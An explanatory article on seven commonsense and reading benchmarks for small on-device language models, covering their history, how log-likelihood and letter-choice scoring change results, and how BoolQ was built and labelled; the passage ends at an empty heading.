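# Seven commonsense and reading benchmarks for small language models: BoolQ, QNLI, PIQA, HellaSwag, SocialIQA, ARC-Easy and WinoGrande

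## What the seven benchmarks are and why small models are tested on them

BoolQ, QNLI, PIQA, HellaSwag, SocialIQA, ARC-Easy and WinoGrande are seven sets of English test questions about short texts, school science and everyday life. Researchers published them in 2018 and 2019 to measure how well computer programs understand language. Each is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers that anyone can use to score and compare models. Today readers are most likely to see them in the model card (the fact sheet a developer publishes with a model) or research paper for a language model small enough to run on a phone, usually as one row of percentages.

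*MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a Meta model with 345 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The model answered 53.8% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, 62.4% on BoolQ, 68.6% on PIQA, 44.7% on SocialIQA, 49.6% on HellaSwag and 57.6% on WinoGrande.

### Small models and the devices they run on

A small language model is one that fits on an edge device, meaning a phone, laptop or embedded board rather than a data-centre server. Most have under 4 billion parameters, and the largest have about 9 billion. Researchers set different size limits. *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, for devices from smartwatches to tablets. *SLM-Bench* (Pham, Kieu and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at fewer than 7 billion, but includes Mistral-7B,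 which its table lists at exactly 7 billion.

Memory limits the size of the models that phones can run. Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that an app should use no more than a tenth of a phone's working memory, which was 6 GB on an iPhone 15 and 12 GB on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. Developers therefore rely on quantisation, which reduces the memory a model needs by storing its weights at lower numerical precision, often 4 bits. A billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits and half a gigabyte at 4 bits. Battery life is also a constraint. Liu and colleagues estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model producing ten tokens (words or pieces of words) a second would drain a full iPhone in under two hours. Phones now have more memory, and Chen, Huang and colleagues allowed a model about 5 GB in *MobileMoE* (2026).

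Developers usually make a model that small to build a local assistant, a language model that runs on the user's own device and answers questions, follows instructions, edits text or operates apps. The seven benchmarks involve almost none of this, since in each one the model chooses between prewritten answers.

### What each test contains

Accuracies are easy to misread without knowing the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four. In the MobileLLM row, the 49.6 on HellaSwag, which has four options, is 24.6 points above chance, while the 68.6 on PIQA, which has two, is 18.6 points above. The majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, is a second reference point that matters when the answers are unevenly split. BoolQ has more "yes" than "no" answers, so always answering "yes" scores well above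 50%.

The option counts below for HellaSwag, WinoGrande, SocialIQA and PIQA match those in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021). A few ARC-Easy questions have three or five options instead of four.

| Benchmark | Ability claimed | What the model receives | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (Boolean Questions) | Reading comprehension | A passage and a yes/no question | 2 | 50% |
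| QNLI (Question-answering Natural Language Inference) | Recognising whether a text answers a question | A question and one sentence | 2 | 50% |
| PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) | Physical common sense | A practical goal and possible ways to reach it | 2 | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about how events unfold | The start of a short description and possible endings | 4 | 25% |
| SocialIQA (Social Intelligence QA) | Social common sense | A short situation and a question about the people in it | 3 | 33% |
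| ARC-Easy (AI2 Reasoning Challenge, easy part) | School science | A question from a school science exam | 4 | 25% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to, using common sense | A sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it | 2 | 50% |

The second column lists the skill each benchmark is claimed to test, but a model can score well without that skill. One way is by using an artefact, an unintended pattern in a dataset that gives away the right answer. Hoffmann and colleagues had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, pick HellaSwag endings without seeing the beginnings, and it was right 57.0% of the time. Such a benchmark has a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Someone choosing a model for a phone may care more about criterion validity, which is whether a test's scores correlate with performance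 on some outside task that matters. A poor test of common sense might still rank phone models in roughly the order that their users would.

### How the tests came together

The seven benchmarks came from separate projects. Developers of small models now mostly use them differently from how their makers expected, which was for fine-tuning, the standard procedure in 2018 and 2019. Researchers took a model already trained on a large body of general text (a pre-trained or "base" model), trained it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task, and then scored it on questions held back from that training. The benchmarks therefore came with large training sets. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) still uses six of them this way, and lists about 170,000 training examples across those six and two other tasks.

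In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning its weights for each task. They argued that fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task, and that a large model trained on narrow data can exploit spurious patterns, so its score overstates its skill. They gave GPT-3 only an instruction (the zero-shot setting) or an instruction with worked examples, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

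Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two dozen or more datasets, including five of the seven benchmarks: PIQA, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ. They put PIQA and ARC under common sense, HellaSwag under text completion, and WinoGrande with older pronoun puzzles, and they included BoolQ as one of eight parts of a suite called SuperGLUE. They also tested seven smaller versions of the model, starting at 125 million parameters, several of which would now count as small.

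DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, added SocialIQA to PIQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag and encouraged other developers to use it because even Gopher scored poorly on it. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on Chinchilla, then grouped HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, SocialIQA and BoolQ under the heading "Common Sense" and compared Chinchilla's zero-shot scores with the best fine-tuned ones. Chinchilla scored 51.3% on SocialIQA, against 83.2% for the best fine-tuned model, and 74.9% on WinoGrande, against 91.3%. Models tested zero-shot still had plenty of room to improve on benchmarks where fine-tuned models were close to the maximum score.

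The list settled in February 2023, when Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, tested Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on what they called "eight standard common sense reasoning benchmarks". These were BoolQ, PIQA, SocialIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, the harder ARC-Challenge, and OpenBookQA, which also tests elementary science. The GPT-3 paper had used seven of the eight and DeepMind had used SocialIQA, but "standard" was an overstatement because no earlier model in the LLaMA comparison table had a score on all eight. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM lacked SocialIQA, while Gopher and Chinchilla lacked both ARC tests and OpenBookQA.

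Researchers working on smaller and cheaper models soon adopted the list. *LLM-QAT* (2023), on training models to withstand quantisation, used the same eight tests three months later. *MobileVLM* (2023), on a phone assistant that handles images and text, reported five of the seven for its language models of 1.4 and 2.7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used all eight of the LLaMA tests in February 2024.

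The average over the eight benchmarks also guided MobileLLM's design. Liu and colleagues trained 19 models of about 125 and 350 million parameters to compare deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones, and the deep ones scored higher on most of the tests. They kept a new activation function (a small operation inside each layer) because it raised the 125-million-parameter model's average from 42.6 to 43.9. They let the model's input and output share one table of word representations because this saved 16 million parameters and lowered the average by only 0.2 points. The benchmarks have thus influenced the design of phone models, so their validity matters more than if they were used only for advertising.

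QNLI is outside this lineage because it comes from GLUE, a 2018 suite for fine-tuned models. A finding by Brown and colleagues may partly explain why developers of models without fine-tuning didn't adopt it. GPT-3 was weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences. On RTE, a task similar to QNLI that tests whether one sentence implies another, only the largest of their eight models clearly beat chance.

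### The set in 2025 and 2026

SLM-Bench does include QNLI, along with the rest of the seven except SocialIQA. It scored 15 small models on 23 datasets. The other datasets range from mathematics problems to sorting customer-support messages and legal texts. Pham and colleagues chose datasets widely used in earlier studies so that results would be comparable. They ran the models on two server processors and two NVIDIA Jetson boards, a common type of edge device.

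Pham and colleagues fine-tuned each model before scoring it, so their accuracies cannot be compared directly with the zero-shot figures in most other papers. The formats also look wrong, because their sample items have four options for PIQA and two for HellaSwag, the reverse of the originals. They do not yet test instruction following, which a local assistant does constantly, but they plan to add it.

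MobileMoE, which Meta released in May 2026, is a family of models that activate only part of their parameters for each token. Chen and colleagues scored it on 14 "foundational" benchmarks, including all of the seven except QNLI. Four of these researchers had also worked on MobileLLM, so part of the continuity comes from one group reusing its own benchmarks. Researchers outside Meta use them too. Lu and colleagues tested 68 small models from 24 organisations on ten datasets, including five of the seven. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) uses HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes HellaSwag as still among the most popular default choices. None of the papers named here reports all seven, so the published results for any two models will often overlap only partly.

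The skills these tests are said to measure have changed over time. DeepMind filed BoolQ under common sense, Chen and colleagues file it under reading, and Pham and colleagues file it under question answering. *MobileVLM* classes BoolQ as common sense but puts PIQA and HellaSwag, which most other papers treat as the core of common sense, under "language understanding". The developers' own tables therefore give reason to doubt construct validity, since an average labelled "commonsense reasoning" may include a reading test and a science exam.

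### Why developers keep using them

The first reason to test small models on these benchmarks is that they take little compute. Hoffmann and colleagues scored models on the public validation questions, of which HellaSwag has 10,042, SocialIQA 1,954, PIQA 1,838 and WinoGrande 1,267. The usual method, log-likelihood scoring, computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the highest, so the model doesn't generate any text. Scoring these four tests takes about 52,000 short calculations, few enough to repeat many times during a training run.

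The rule also involves no random sampling, so the same model with the same prompt should get the same score each time. Hoffmann and colleagues preferred multiple choice because accuracy is more dependable than the automatic metrics for free text, which match human judgement imperfectly, and because human judges are expensive. But they also found that the prompt format and scoring formula could change results by up to 19%.

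Chat tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model, which lacks this training, only continues text, so a test can treat each answer option as a possible continuation. The test format makes a large difference for models this small. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that models with a billion parameters or fewer perform at chance on multiple-choice tests when they must pick from a displayed list, so it also ranks the options by likelihood. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which studies a compact Hindi model, likewise finds that continuation-style tests tend to give more reliable early signals.

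Chat tuning also adds little to some of these scores. Chen and colleagues report that HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande scores level off by the end of pre-training and then stay within two points. Their table doesn't entirely fit this pattern, since their smallest model later loses four points or more on HellaSwag and SocialIQA, but it shows no sign of a general gain from instruction tuning. A developer can therefore check these four scores before running the later training stages.

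Finally, even tiny models score clearly above chance on some of these benchmarks. The smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, with 44 million parameters, scored 62.6% on PIQA, about 13 points above chance, and 42.0% on SocialIQA, about nine points above. It scored close to chance on HellaSwag (28.0%) and WinoGrande (51.3%). WinoGrande scores hardly rose until the models passed a billion parameters.

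Developers often can't use harder tests to tell which of two drafts of a model this small is better, because the scores are close to zero or to chance. Among the instruction-tuned models that Chen and colleagues compared, SmolLM2, with 362 million parameters, solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval and 3.8% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, got 25.8% on GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, which is about what guessing would get. The same SmolLM2 model scored 56.9% on HellaSwag.

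This argument does not cover every newer test. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, the models in the same comparison scored from 31.2% to 73.3%, all well above zero. IFEval is also much closer to what a local assistant does. But it needs a model that already follows instructions, so it is of little use to someone choosing between partly trained base models.

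## How a model's answer becomes a score

Papers that use log-likelihood scoring often name the benchmark but leave out how they computed the score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure, drawing on three years of work on lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks.

### Scoring one question

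An ARC-Easy question asks what Earth's core mostly consists of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, use it as their example. A program such as lm-eval scores it in four steps:

1. It builds a prompt from the word "Question:", the question itself and, on a new line, the word "Answer:".
2. It adds the first option, "basalt", to the end of the prompt and runs the combined text through the model once. At every position in the text, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next.
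3. It looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the option, takes the logarithms and adds them up.
4. It does the same for "iron", "magma" and "quartz", and counts the option with the highest total as the model's answer.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, but avoids tiny numbers. The logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative, so the highest-scoring option is the one whose total is closest to zero. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the highest-scoring option is correct, however narrow its lead. Biderman and colleagues mention the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, as a smoother measure.

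Scoring four options can take up to four runs of the model. One run is enough if every option is a single token, like "yes" and "no" in BoolQ, because the model's output after the prompt already includes the probability of each. For WinoGrande, the program puts each candidate into the gap and scores the rest of the sentence, which is the same for both.

### Correcting for length

Each extra token adds another negative number to the total, so the raw sum favours short options. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the total by the option's length. Another correction, calibration, subtracts the score that the option would get with no question at all. If $x$ is the prompt and $a$ is an option with tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$, the four common scores are:

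- Raw sum: $\log p(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$
- Mean per token: $\log p(a \mid x) \,/\, m$
- Mean per byte: $\log p(a \mid x) \,/\, b$, where $b$ is the option's length in bytes (one byte per character in plain English text)
- Calibrated score: $\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x_0)$, where $x_0$ is a prompt with no question in it, such as the word "Answer:" alone

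These scores can lead to different answers to the same question. The numbers in the example below are invented. Option A has 5 tokens and 20 bytes, and option B has 12 tokens and 50 bytes.

| Score (invented numbers) | Option A | Option B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −10 | −18 | A |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −1.5 | B |
| Mean per byte | −0.50 | −0.36 | B |
| Calibrated score, if the totals without the question are −16 and −21 | +6 | +3 | A |

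As a complete string, A is about 3,000 times as probable as B, so the raw sum picks A. But B's tokens are individually easier to predict, with a typical probability of about 22% against 14% for A's, so both means pick B. Calibration picks A because the question raised A's total by 6 and B's by only 3. If B is the right answer, the model's answer is scored as correct under both means and wrong under the raw sum and calibration.

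Gu and colleagues measured how much this matters on real benchmarks. They scored 15 base models from 2024 and earlier, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using all four formulas (with characters in place of bytes). These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per token | Per character | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| SocialIQA | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 |
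| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 |

On HellaSwag, the choice between the raw sum and the mean per character changes the average by 17 points, and the mean per character was best for all 15 models. On PIQA and ARC-Easy, the same choice changes the average by less than two points. WinoGrande is missing from the table because the scored text is the same for both candidates, so the formula makes no difference.

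Gu and colleagues mostly recommend the formula that gives the highest accuracy, which is the mean per character for HellaSwag, SocialIQA, ARC-Easy and PIQA. For BoolQ they recommend the raw sum, even though dividing by the number of characters gives slightly higher average accuracy. The division helps only because "yes" has one more letter than "no", which nudges models towards "yes". This raised Pythia-1B's score by 4.5 points.

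The BoolQ case shows that the highest-scoring formula isn't always the most valid. Length normalisation can also overcorrect. The first few tokens of any text are the hardest to predict, so a long option can have a better average than a short one for reasons unrelated to the question. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* found that HellaSwag scores still favour longer endings after normalisation.

Calibration does badly on all five benchmarks in the table, but it helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. Gu and colleagues' example is "whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to produce than "bathtub" whatever the question. On OpenBookQA, the elementary science test in the LLaMA list, calibration raised the average from 33.0% to 54.1%. It can also remove a model's preference for certain labels. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) uses length-normalised scores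 for HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande. It uses calibrated scores for four other tasks in which the same few labels, such as names of emotions, recur across questions.

### Continuations and letters

The four steps above use the continuation format, which many papers call "cloze". The model receives each option separately. In the letter-choice format, the prompt lists all the options with labels, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D after the word "Answer:". Each letter is one token, so the options' lengths no longer matter and one run per question is enough.

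The continuation format doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only next to the others. In the letter-choice format, the order of the options can affect the score, because a weak model may tend to pick one label whatever the question is.

Gu and colleagues tested the same 15 models in both formats, with five worked examples in every prompt. The table shows three of the models. Each cell gives the accuracy by letter, then the accuracy by continuation.

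| Benchmark | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 24.3 / 69.5 | 69.6 / 75.3 | 92.4 / 86.6 |
| HellaSwag | 26.2 / 60.8 | 52.4 / 70.3 | 63.8 / 81.8 |
| SocialIQA | 34.9 / 50.4 | 64.3 / 61.1 | 70.2 / 62.6 |
| PIQA | 50.2 / 71.7 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 77.3 / 81.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 / 60.1 | 53.5 / 65.7 | 61.6 / 76.2 |
| BoolQ | 60.7 / 63.6 | 60.1 / 82.3 | 84.8 / 87.5 |

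TinyLlama scores at or within two points of chance on the first five benchmarks when it is scored by letter. It answers more than two-thirds of the ARC-Easy questions correctly when it is scored by continuation, so its letter score gives almost no information about how much school science it has learned.

The likely reason is that choosing a letter is a separate skill. The model has to connect each label to the text beside it, compare the options and then output only the label, which ordinary text seldom requires. Predicting "iron" after a question about Earth's core is much closer to what the model did in pre-training. Biderman and colleagues saw this failure in GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from 2022, which scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy by continuation and 26.5% by letter. They read its output on similar questions and found that it wasn't following the task or the output format.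 They point out that if letter choice had been the convention at the time, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

Models learn to answer by letter during training, sometimes quite suddenly. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options. Its letter scores stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens of training and later overtook its continuation scores. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can answer this way. The original OLMo-7B got 27.0% on ARC-Easy by letter, while the version released in April 2024, with the same number of parameters, got 83.6%. Even Qwen2-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scored 64.9% by letter, better than it did by continuation. The claim that small models cannot answer by letter is therefore out of date, but a developer still has to check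 whether a particular model can.

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), reports that the team preferred the continuation format to letter choice and free writing for comparing model designs, because continuations give a clear signal early in training. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* describes a competition to design tests for partly trained models. The organisers rewrote MMLU as continuations and scored each answer by its raw sum, which gave them usable learning curves where the letter version did not.

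Continuation scores, by contrast, can understate what stronger models know. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 69.0% by continuation and 93.7% by letter. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are partial exceptions because their continuation versions are ordinary text prediction. None of the 15 models scored higher by letter on either benchmark, but in a longer list of 40 models, a few did on HellaSwag, including Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

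The OLMES standard therefore has developers score each model in both formats and report the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the next generation of OLMo models, follows this rule. The rule is fair to both weak and strong models, but it can mix scores from the two formats in one column of a table. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 7B by 2.6 points when both are scored by continuation, by 21.8 points when both are scored by letter, and by 8.4 points when each model's better score is used. All three figures are defensible measures of how much better the newer model is at school science.

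### Worked examples and wording

Gu and colleagues put five worked examples before every test question. They chose the examples by hand from the training set and balanced the answers, because five examples with four A's among them could push a model towards A. Other developers have used anything from 0 to 25 examples. For HellaSwag, Hugging Face's public leaderboard used 10 and Stanford's HELM test suite used none. Gu and colleagues say that using more than five generally changes little.

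Small changes in wording also have little effect on scores, provided the prompt stays natural. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation after the labels, replaced three of the five worked examples, or did both, for five models on ARC-Easy, PIQA and OpenBookQA. Averaging the variants changed no score by more than 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error for tests of this size. The larger differences that Hoffmann and colleagues reported came from changing the scoring formula as well as the prompt.

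### When the model writes its own answer

Developers can test an instruction-tuned model on the text it writes, which is what users of a local assistant see, instead of on its log-probabilities. They put the question in the model's chat template (the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's message from the reply), let the model write a reply, and use a search rule to find the chosen option in it. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, this has been the standard method for instruction-tuned models since about 2024, while log-likelihood scoring is still standard during pre-training.

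The search rule gives no credit for a right answer in an unexpected form, so the score depends on both correctness and whether the model follows the format. Biderman and colleagues warn that rules written with one model's style in mind can favour models that write similarly.

Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter for phone-sized models. They tested 13 instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. One method used log-likelihood scoring, and two let the model reason in writing before it answered, with or without the chat template. Four of the models scored as follows, in per cent:

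| Model | Log-likelihood | Written answer, no chat template | Written answer, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-Pro | 11.5 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.1 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.1 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 31.5 | 38.8 | 48.9 |

MobileLLM-Pro ranks last of the four models by log-likelihood but second with the chat template. Gemma's score of 0.0 is worse than guessing, so the cause is almost certainly the format of its replies, not a lack of knowledge. Qwen3.5 2B gains 17 points when it can write in the layout it was trained on. Chen and colleagues avoided chat templates in their main MMLU-Pro comparison because the templates lowered the scores of 9 of the 13 models. That is reasonable for comparing knowledge, but an assistant on a phone normally runs with its template, so its developer may need to know about a failure like Gemma's.

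There is less evidence on the seven benchmarks themselves. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* compared the two methods on HellaSwag, but tested written answers only on models with 32 billion parameters, because larger models are more likely to reply in the required form. Qwen 2.5 scored about 84% by log-likelihood and 92% by writing the number of its chosen ending, while OLMo 2 scored about 87% by log-likelihood and 86% by writing. Only Qwen 2.5 scored higher by writing, so no fixed conversion can turn one kind of score into the other.

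### MobileMoE's settings

Chen and colleagues give their complete settings for the MobileMoE comparison. They ran six of these seven benchmarks in lm-eval, with no worked examples. For HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy they report "acc_norm", which is accuracy after dividing each option's summed log-probability by its length in bytes. For BoolQ, SocialIQA and WinoGrande they report "acc", which uses the sum without dividing it.

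These choices match the OLMES formulas on every benchmark except SocialIQA, where using the raw sum lowered the scores of the models that Gu and colleagues tested by an average of 5.9 points. The same model could therefore score lower on SocialIQA in the MobileMoE table than in an OLMES table. Within the MobileMoE table, ARC-Easy has no worked examples and ARC-Challenge has 25, so the drop in score between them does not depend only on how much harder the questions are.

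Numerical precision matters too, because phones usually run quantised models. In their main chart, Chen and colleagues plot accuracy against the memory each model would need at 4 bits, but they measured accuracy at 16 bits. So the chart doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if quantised to 4 bits.

### Comparing two papers' tables

The same model's published scores on ARC-Challenge can differ widely. Hugging Face's leaderboard listed Llama 3 8B at 60.2%, while Meta's model card listed it at 78.6%. Both used prompts with 25 worked examples, but the leaderboard scored the answers as continuations and Meta scored answer letters. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard and by 11 points in Meta's figures. Comparing one model's score from the leaderboard with another's from Meta could therefore rank them wrongly.

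Biderman and colleagues advise researchers not to copy scores from other papers unless they can confirm that the same code produced them. Researchers sometimes can't follow this advice. Touvron and colleagues had to copy the PaLM and Chinchilla scores for their LLaMA comparison because neither model was public, so the table that established the list of eight tests combined scores from different evaluation set-ups.

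The format is the first thing to check for the seven benchmarks, since it can move a small model's score by 45 points. The formula comes next for HellaSwag and SocialIQA, but matters much less for the others. Two results from lm-eval are usually comparable if the task name, software version, number of worked examples and metric all match. The label "zero-shot HellaSwag" is not enough, because lm-eval reports both "acc" and "acc_norm" for the same run and a paper may print either. If these details are missing, it is safer to compare models within a single table whose makers ran every model themselves, as Chen and colleagues did.

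## BoolQ and QNLI: finding an answer in a text

Two of the seven benchmarks, BoolQ and QNLI, test reading. In BoolQ, a model answers a yes/no question about a paragraph, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence answers a question. Both take their texts from Wikipedia, but people typed BoolQ's questions into a search engine, while paid workers wrote QNLI's questions with the text in front of them.

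### From search queries to yes/no questions

Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, wanted questions from people who did not already know the answer. Workers who write test statements about a given text tend to produce ones that need only shallow reading. The researchers therefore started from anonymised queries to Google's search engine and processed them in five steps:

1. They kept queries that were long enough and began with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is", "has" or "can".
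2. They dropped a query unless a Wikipedia page was among the first five search results.
3. A human annotator judged whether the question was clear, unambiguous and factual, before seeing the page.
4. The annotator looked through the page for a passage with enough information to answer the question, or marked the question "not answerable".
5. If there was such a passage, the annotator recorded "yes" or "no".

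This produced about 13,000 questions. Clark and colleagues added 3,000 more from Natural Questions, an earlier dataset built with the same procedure, for a total of 16,000. They used 9,400 for training and 3,200 each for validation and testing. A typical question has 9 tokens and a typical passage has 108.

BoolQ's main strength is the source of its questions. One of the researchers sorted 200 of them by topic and found that 22% were about films, television and music, 22% about nature and science, 11% about sport and 10% about law and government. People plausibly ask a local assistant similar questions. But nobody designed the questions to test a particular skill, so it is hard to say what a BoolQ score measures beyond the ability to answer yes/no questions about a paragraph.

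### What a question requires

One BoolQ question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the team has reached the finals once and lost to the Pittsburgh Penguins in 2016. To answer "no", a reader has to know that a team wins the Cup by winning the finals and notice that "once" rules out any other finals. A model that only matched words might well answer "yes", because the team and the Cup appear in both the question and the passage.

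Clark and colleagues sorted questions by the reasoning they need, using a slightly earlier version of the dataset:

| Reasoning | Share | Example question | What the passage reports | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38.7% | Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? | Brown joined the Pro Football Hall of Fame in 2015 | Yes |
| An example settles it | 11.8% | Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan? | Three plants supply about 30% of its electricity | Yes |
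| Outside knowledge | 8.5% | Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? | The crew films the series in Toronto | No |
| Implied by the wording | 8.5% | Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure? | Aircraft designers try to bring one as close as possible to the other | No |
| Missing mention | 6.6% | Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team? | The daughter competed in the 2018 US trials, with no word of her qualifying | No |
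| Other inference | 25.9% | Is the sea snake the most venomous snake? | The inland taipan has the most toxic venom | No |

Fewer than four in ten BoolQ questions can be answered just by recognizing a paraphrase in the passage. Clark and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who want a simple fact usually ask for it directly ("When was Obama born?") and use a yes/no question for something more complicated. Negation is also rare in both the questions and the passages, so answering "no" usually requires inferring that one positive statement rules out another.

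### How far to trust the labels

Only one annotator labelled each BoolQ question. To check the labels, three of the researchers answered 110 random questions and settled their disagreements by discussion. The original label matched their answer 90% of the time. Six of the 11 mismatches were debatable, and in the other five the annotator had misunderstood the passage. Clark and colleagues considered this good enough and preferred a larger dataset to a second label for each question.

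The BoolQ paper also uses the 90% as its estimate of human accuracy. With a sample of 110, the true figure could plausibly be between about 84% and 96%. If roughly one label in twenty is wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would still score about 95%.

*Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues, 2021) found a similar error rate when annotators answered BoolQ validation questions again without seeing the original labels. Five people answered the same 247 questions, and the majority disagreed with the original answer on 16 of them (6.5%). The annotators saw about 500 words around the original passage, taken from a different snapshot of Wikipedia, so some disagreements may reflect a different text rather than a mistake.

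### What counts as a good score

About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. "Yes" is the more common answer in all seven topic groups that Clark and colleagues counted, from 54.5% for sport to 87.5% for fictional events, although the fictional group had only eight questions. Knowing a question's topic alone therefore doesn't help a model beat the 62% baseline.

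The table puts Clark and colleagues' 2019 results on the validation questions next to the 2024 scores of small models from the MobileLLM and OLMES papers. The OLMES scores use the continuation format with five worked examples.

| Model | Year | Set-up | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | | | 62.2% |
| MobileLLM, 345 million parameters | 2024 | No fine-tuning | 62.4% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 2024 | Five worked examples | 63.6% |
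| BERT, large version | 2019 | Fine-tuned on BoolQ | 78.1% |
| BERT, large version | 2019 | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI, then BoolQ | 82.2% |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | 2024 | Five worked examples | 82.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2024 | Five worked examples | 87.5% |

The best method that Clark and colleagues tried combined BERT with MultiNLI, and it scored 80.4% on the separate test questions. BERT is a Google model from 2018 whose large version has about 340 million parameters. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the gain from MultiNLI came from its contradictions. When Clark and colleagues removed them, BERT's validation score fell from 82.2% to 78.4%, almost the same as without MultiNLI. That fits their observation that "no" answers usually depend on spotting an incompatible statement.

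MobileLLM and TinyLlama both score within sampling error (about 1.7 points either way on the full validation set of 3,270 questions) of always answering "yes". Their scores are therefore no evidence that they understood the passages, though they may not have answered "yes" every time. Below 62%, a BoolQ score mostly measures how strongly a model favours "yes".

The imbalance can also distort scores above the baseline. A model that gets 90% of the "yes" questions right and only 30% of the "no" questions scores 67% on BoolQ, which looks like modest progress even though the model gets most of the "no" questions wrong. Separate accuracies for the "yes" and "no" questions would show the problem, as would their average, which is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

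### Answering without reading the passage

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ's questions alone, and it scored 64.5%. With the passages alone, it scored 66.7%. Both scores are close to the 62.2% baseline, so the dataset had few artefacts that a 2019 model could use. BERT may have scored slightly higher with the passages because plain factual paragraphs, such as the introductions of Wikipedia articles, seem to go with "yes" answers.

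The question-only result is weaker evidence about current models. Many of the questions are about public facts, such as whether the US men's team has ever won the World Cup or whether New Hampshire has a seat belt law. A model with billions of parameters, trained on far more text than BERT, could answer some of these from memory and get credit for reading comprehension without using the passage.

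A developer can check whether a model is answering from memory by scoring it with and without the passages and counting only the difference as evidence of reading. Larger models probably answer from memory more often, since they can store more facts, so some of the 24-point gap between TinyLlama and Llama 3 8B may come from general knowledge rather than better reading.

### Edited questions

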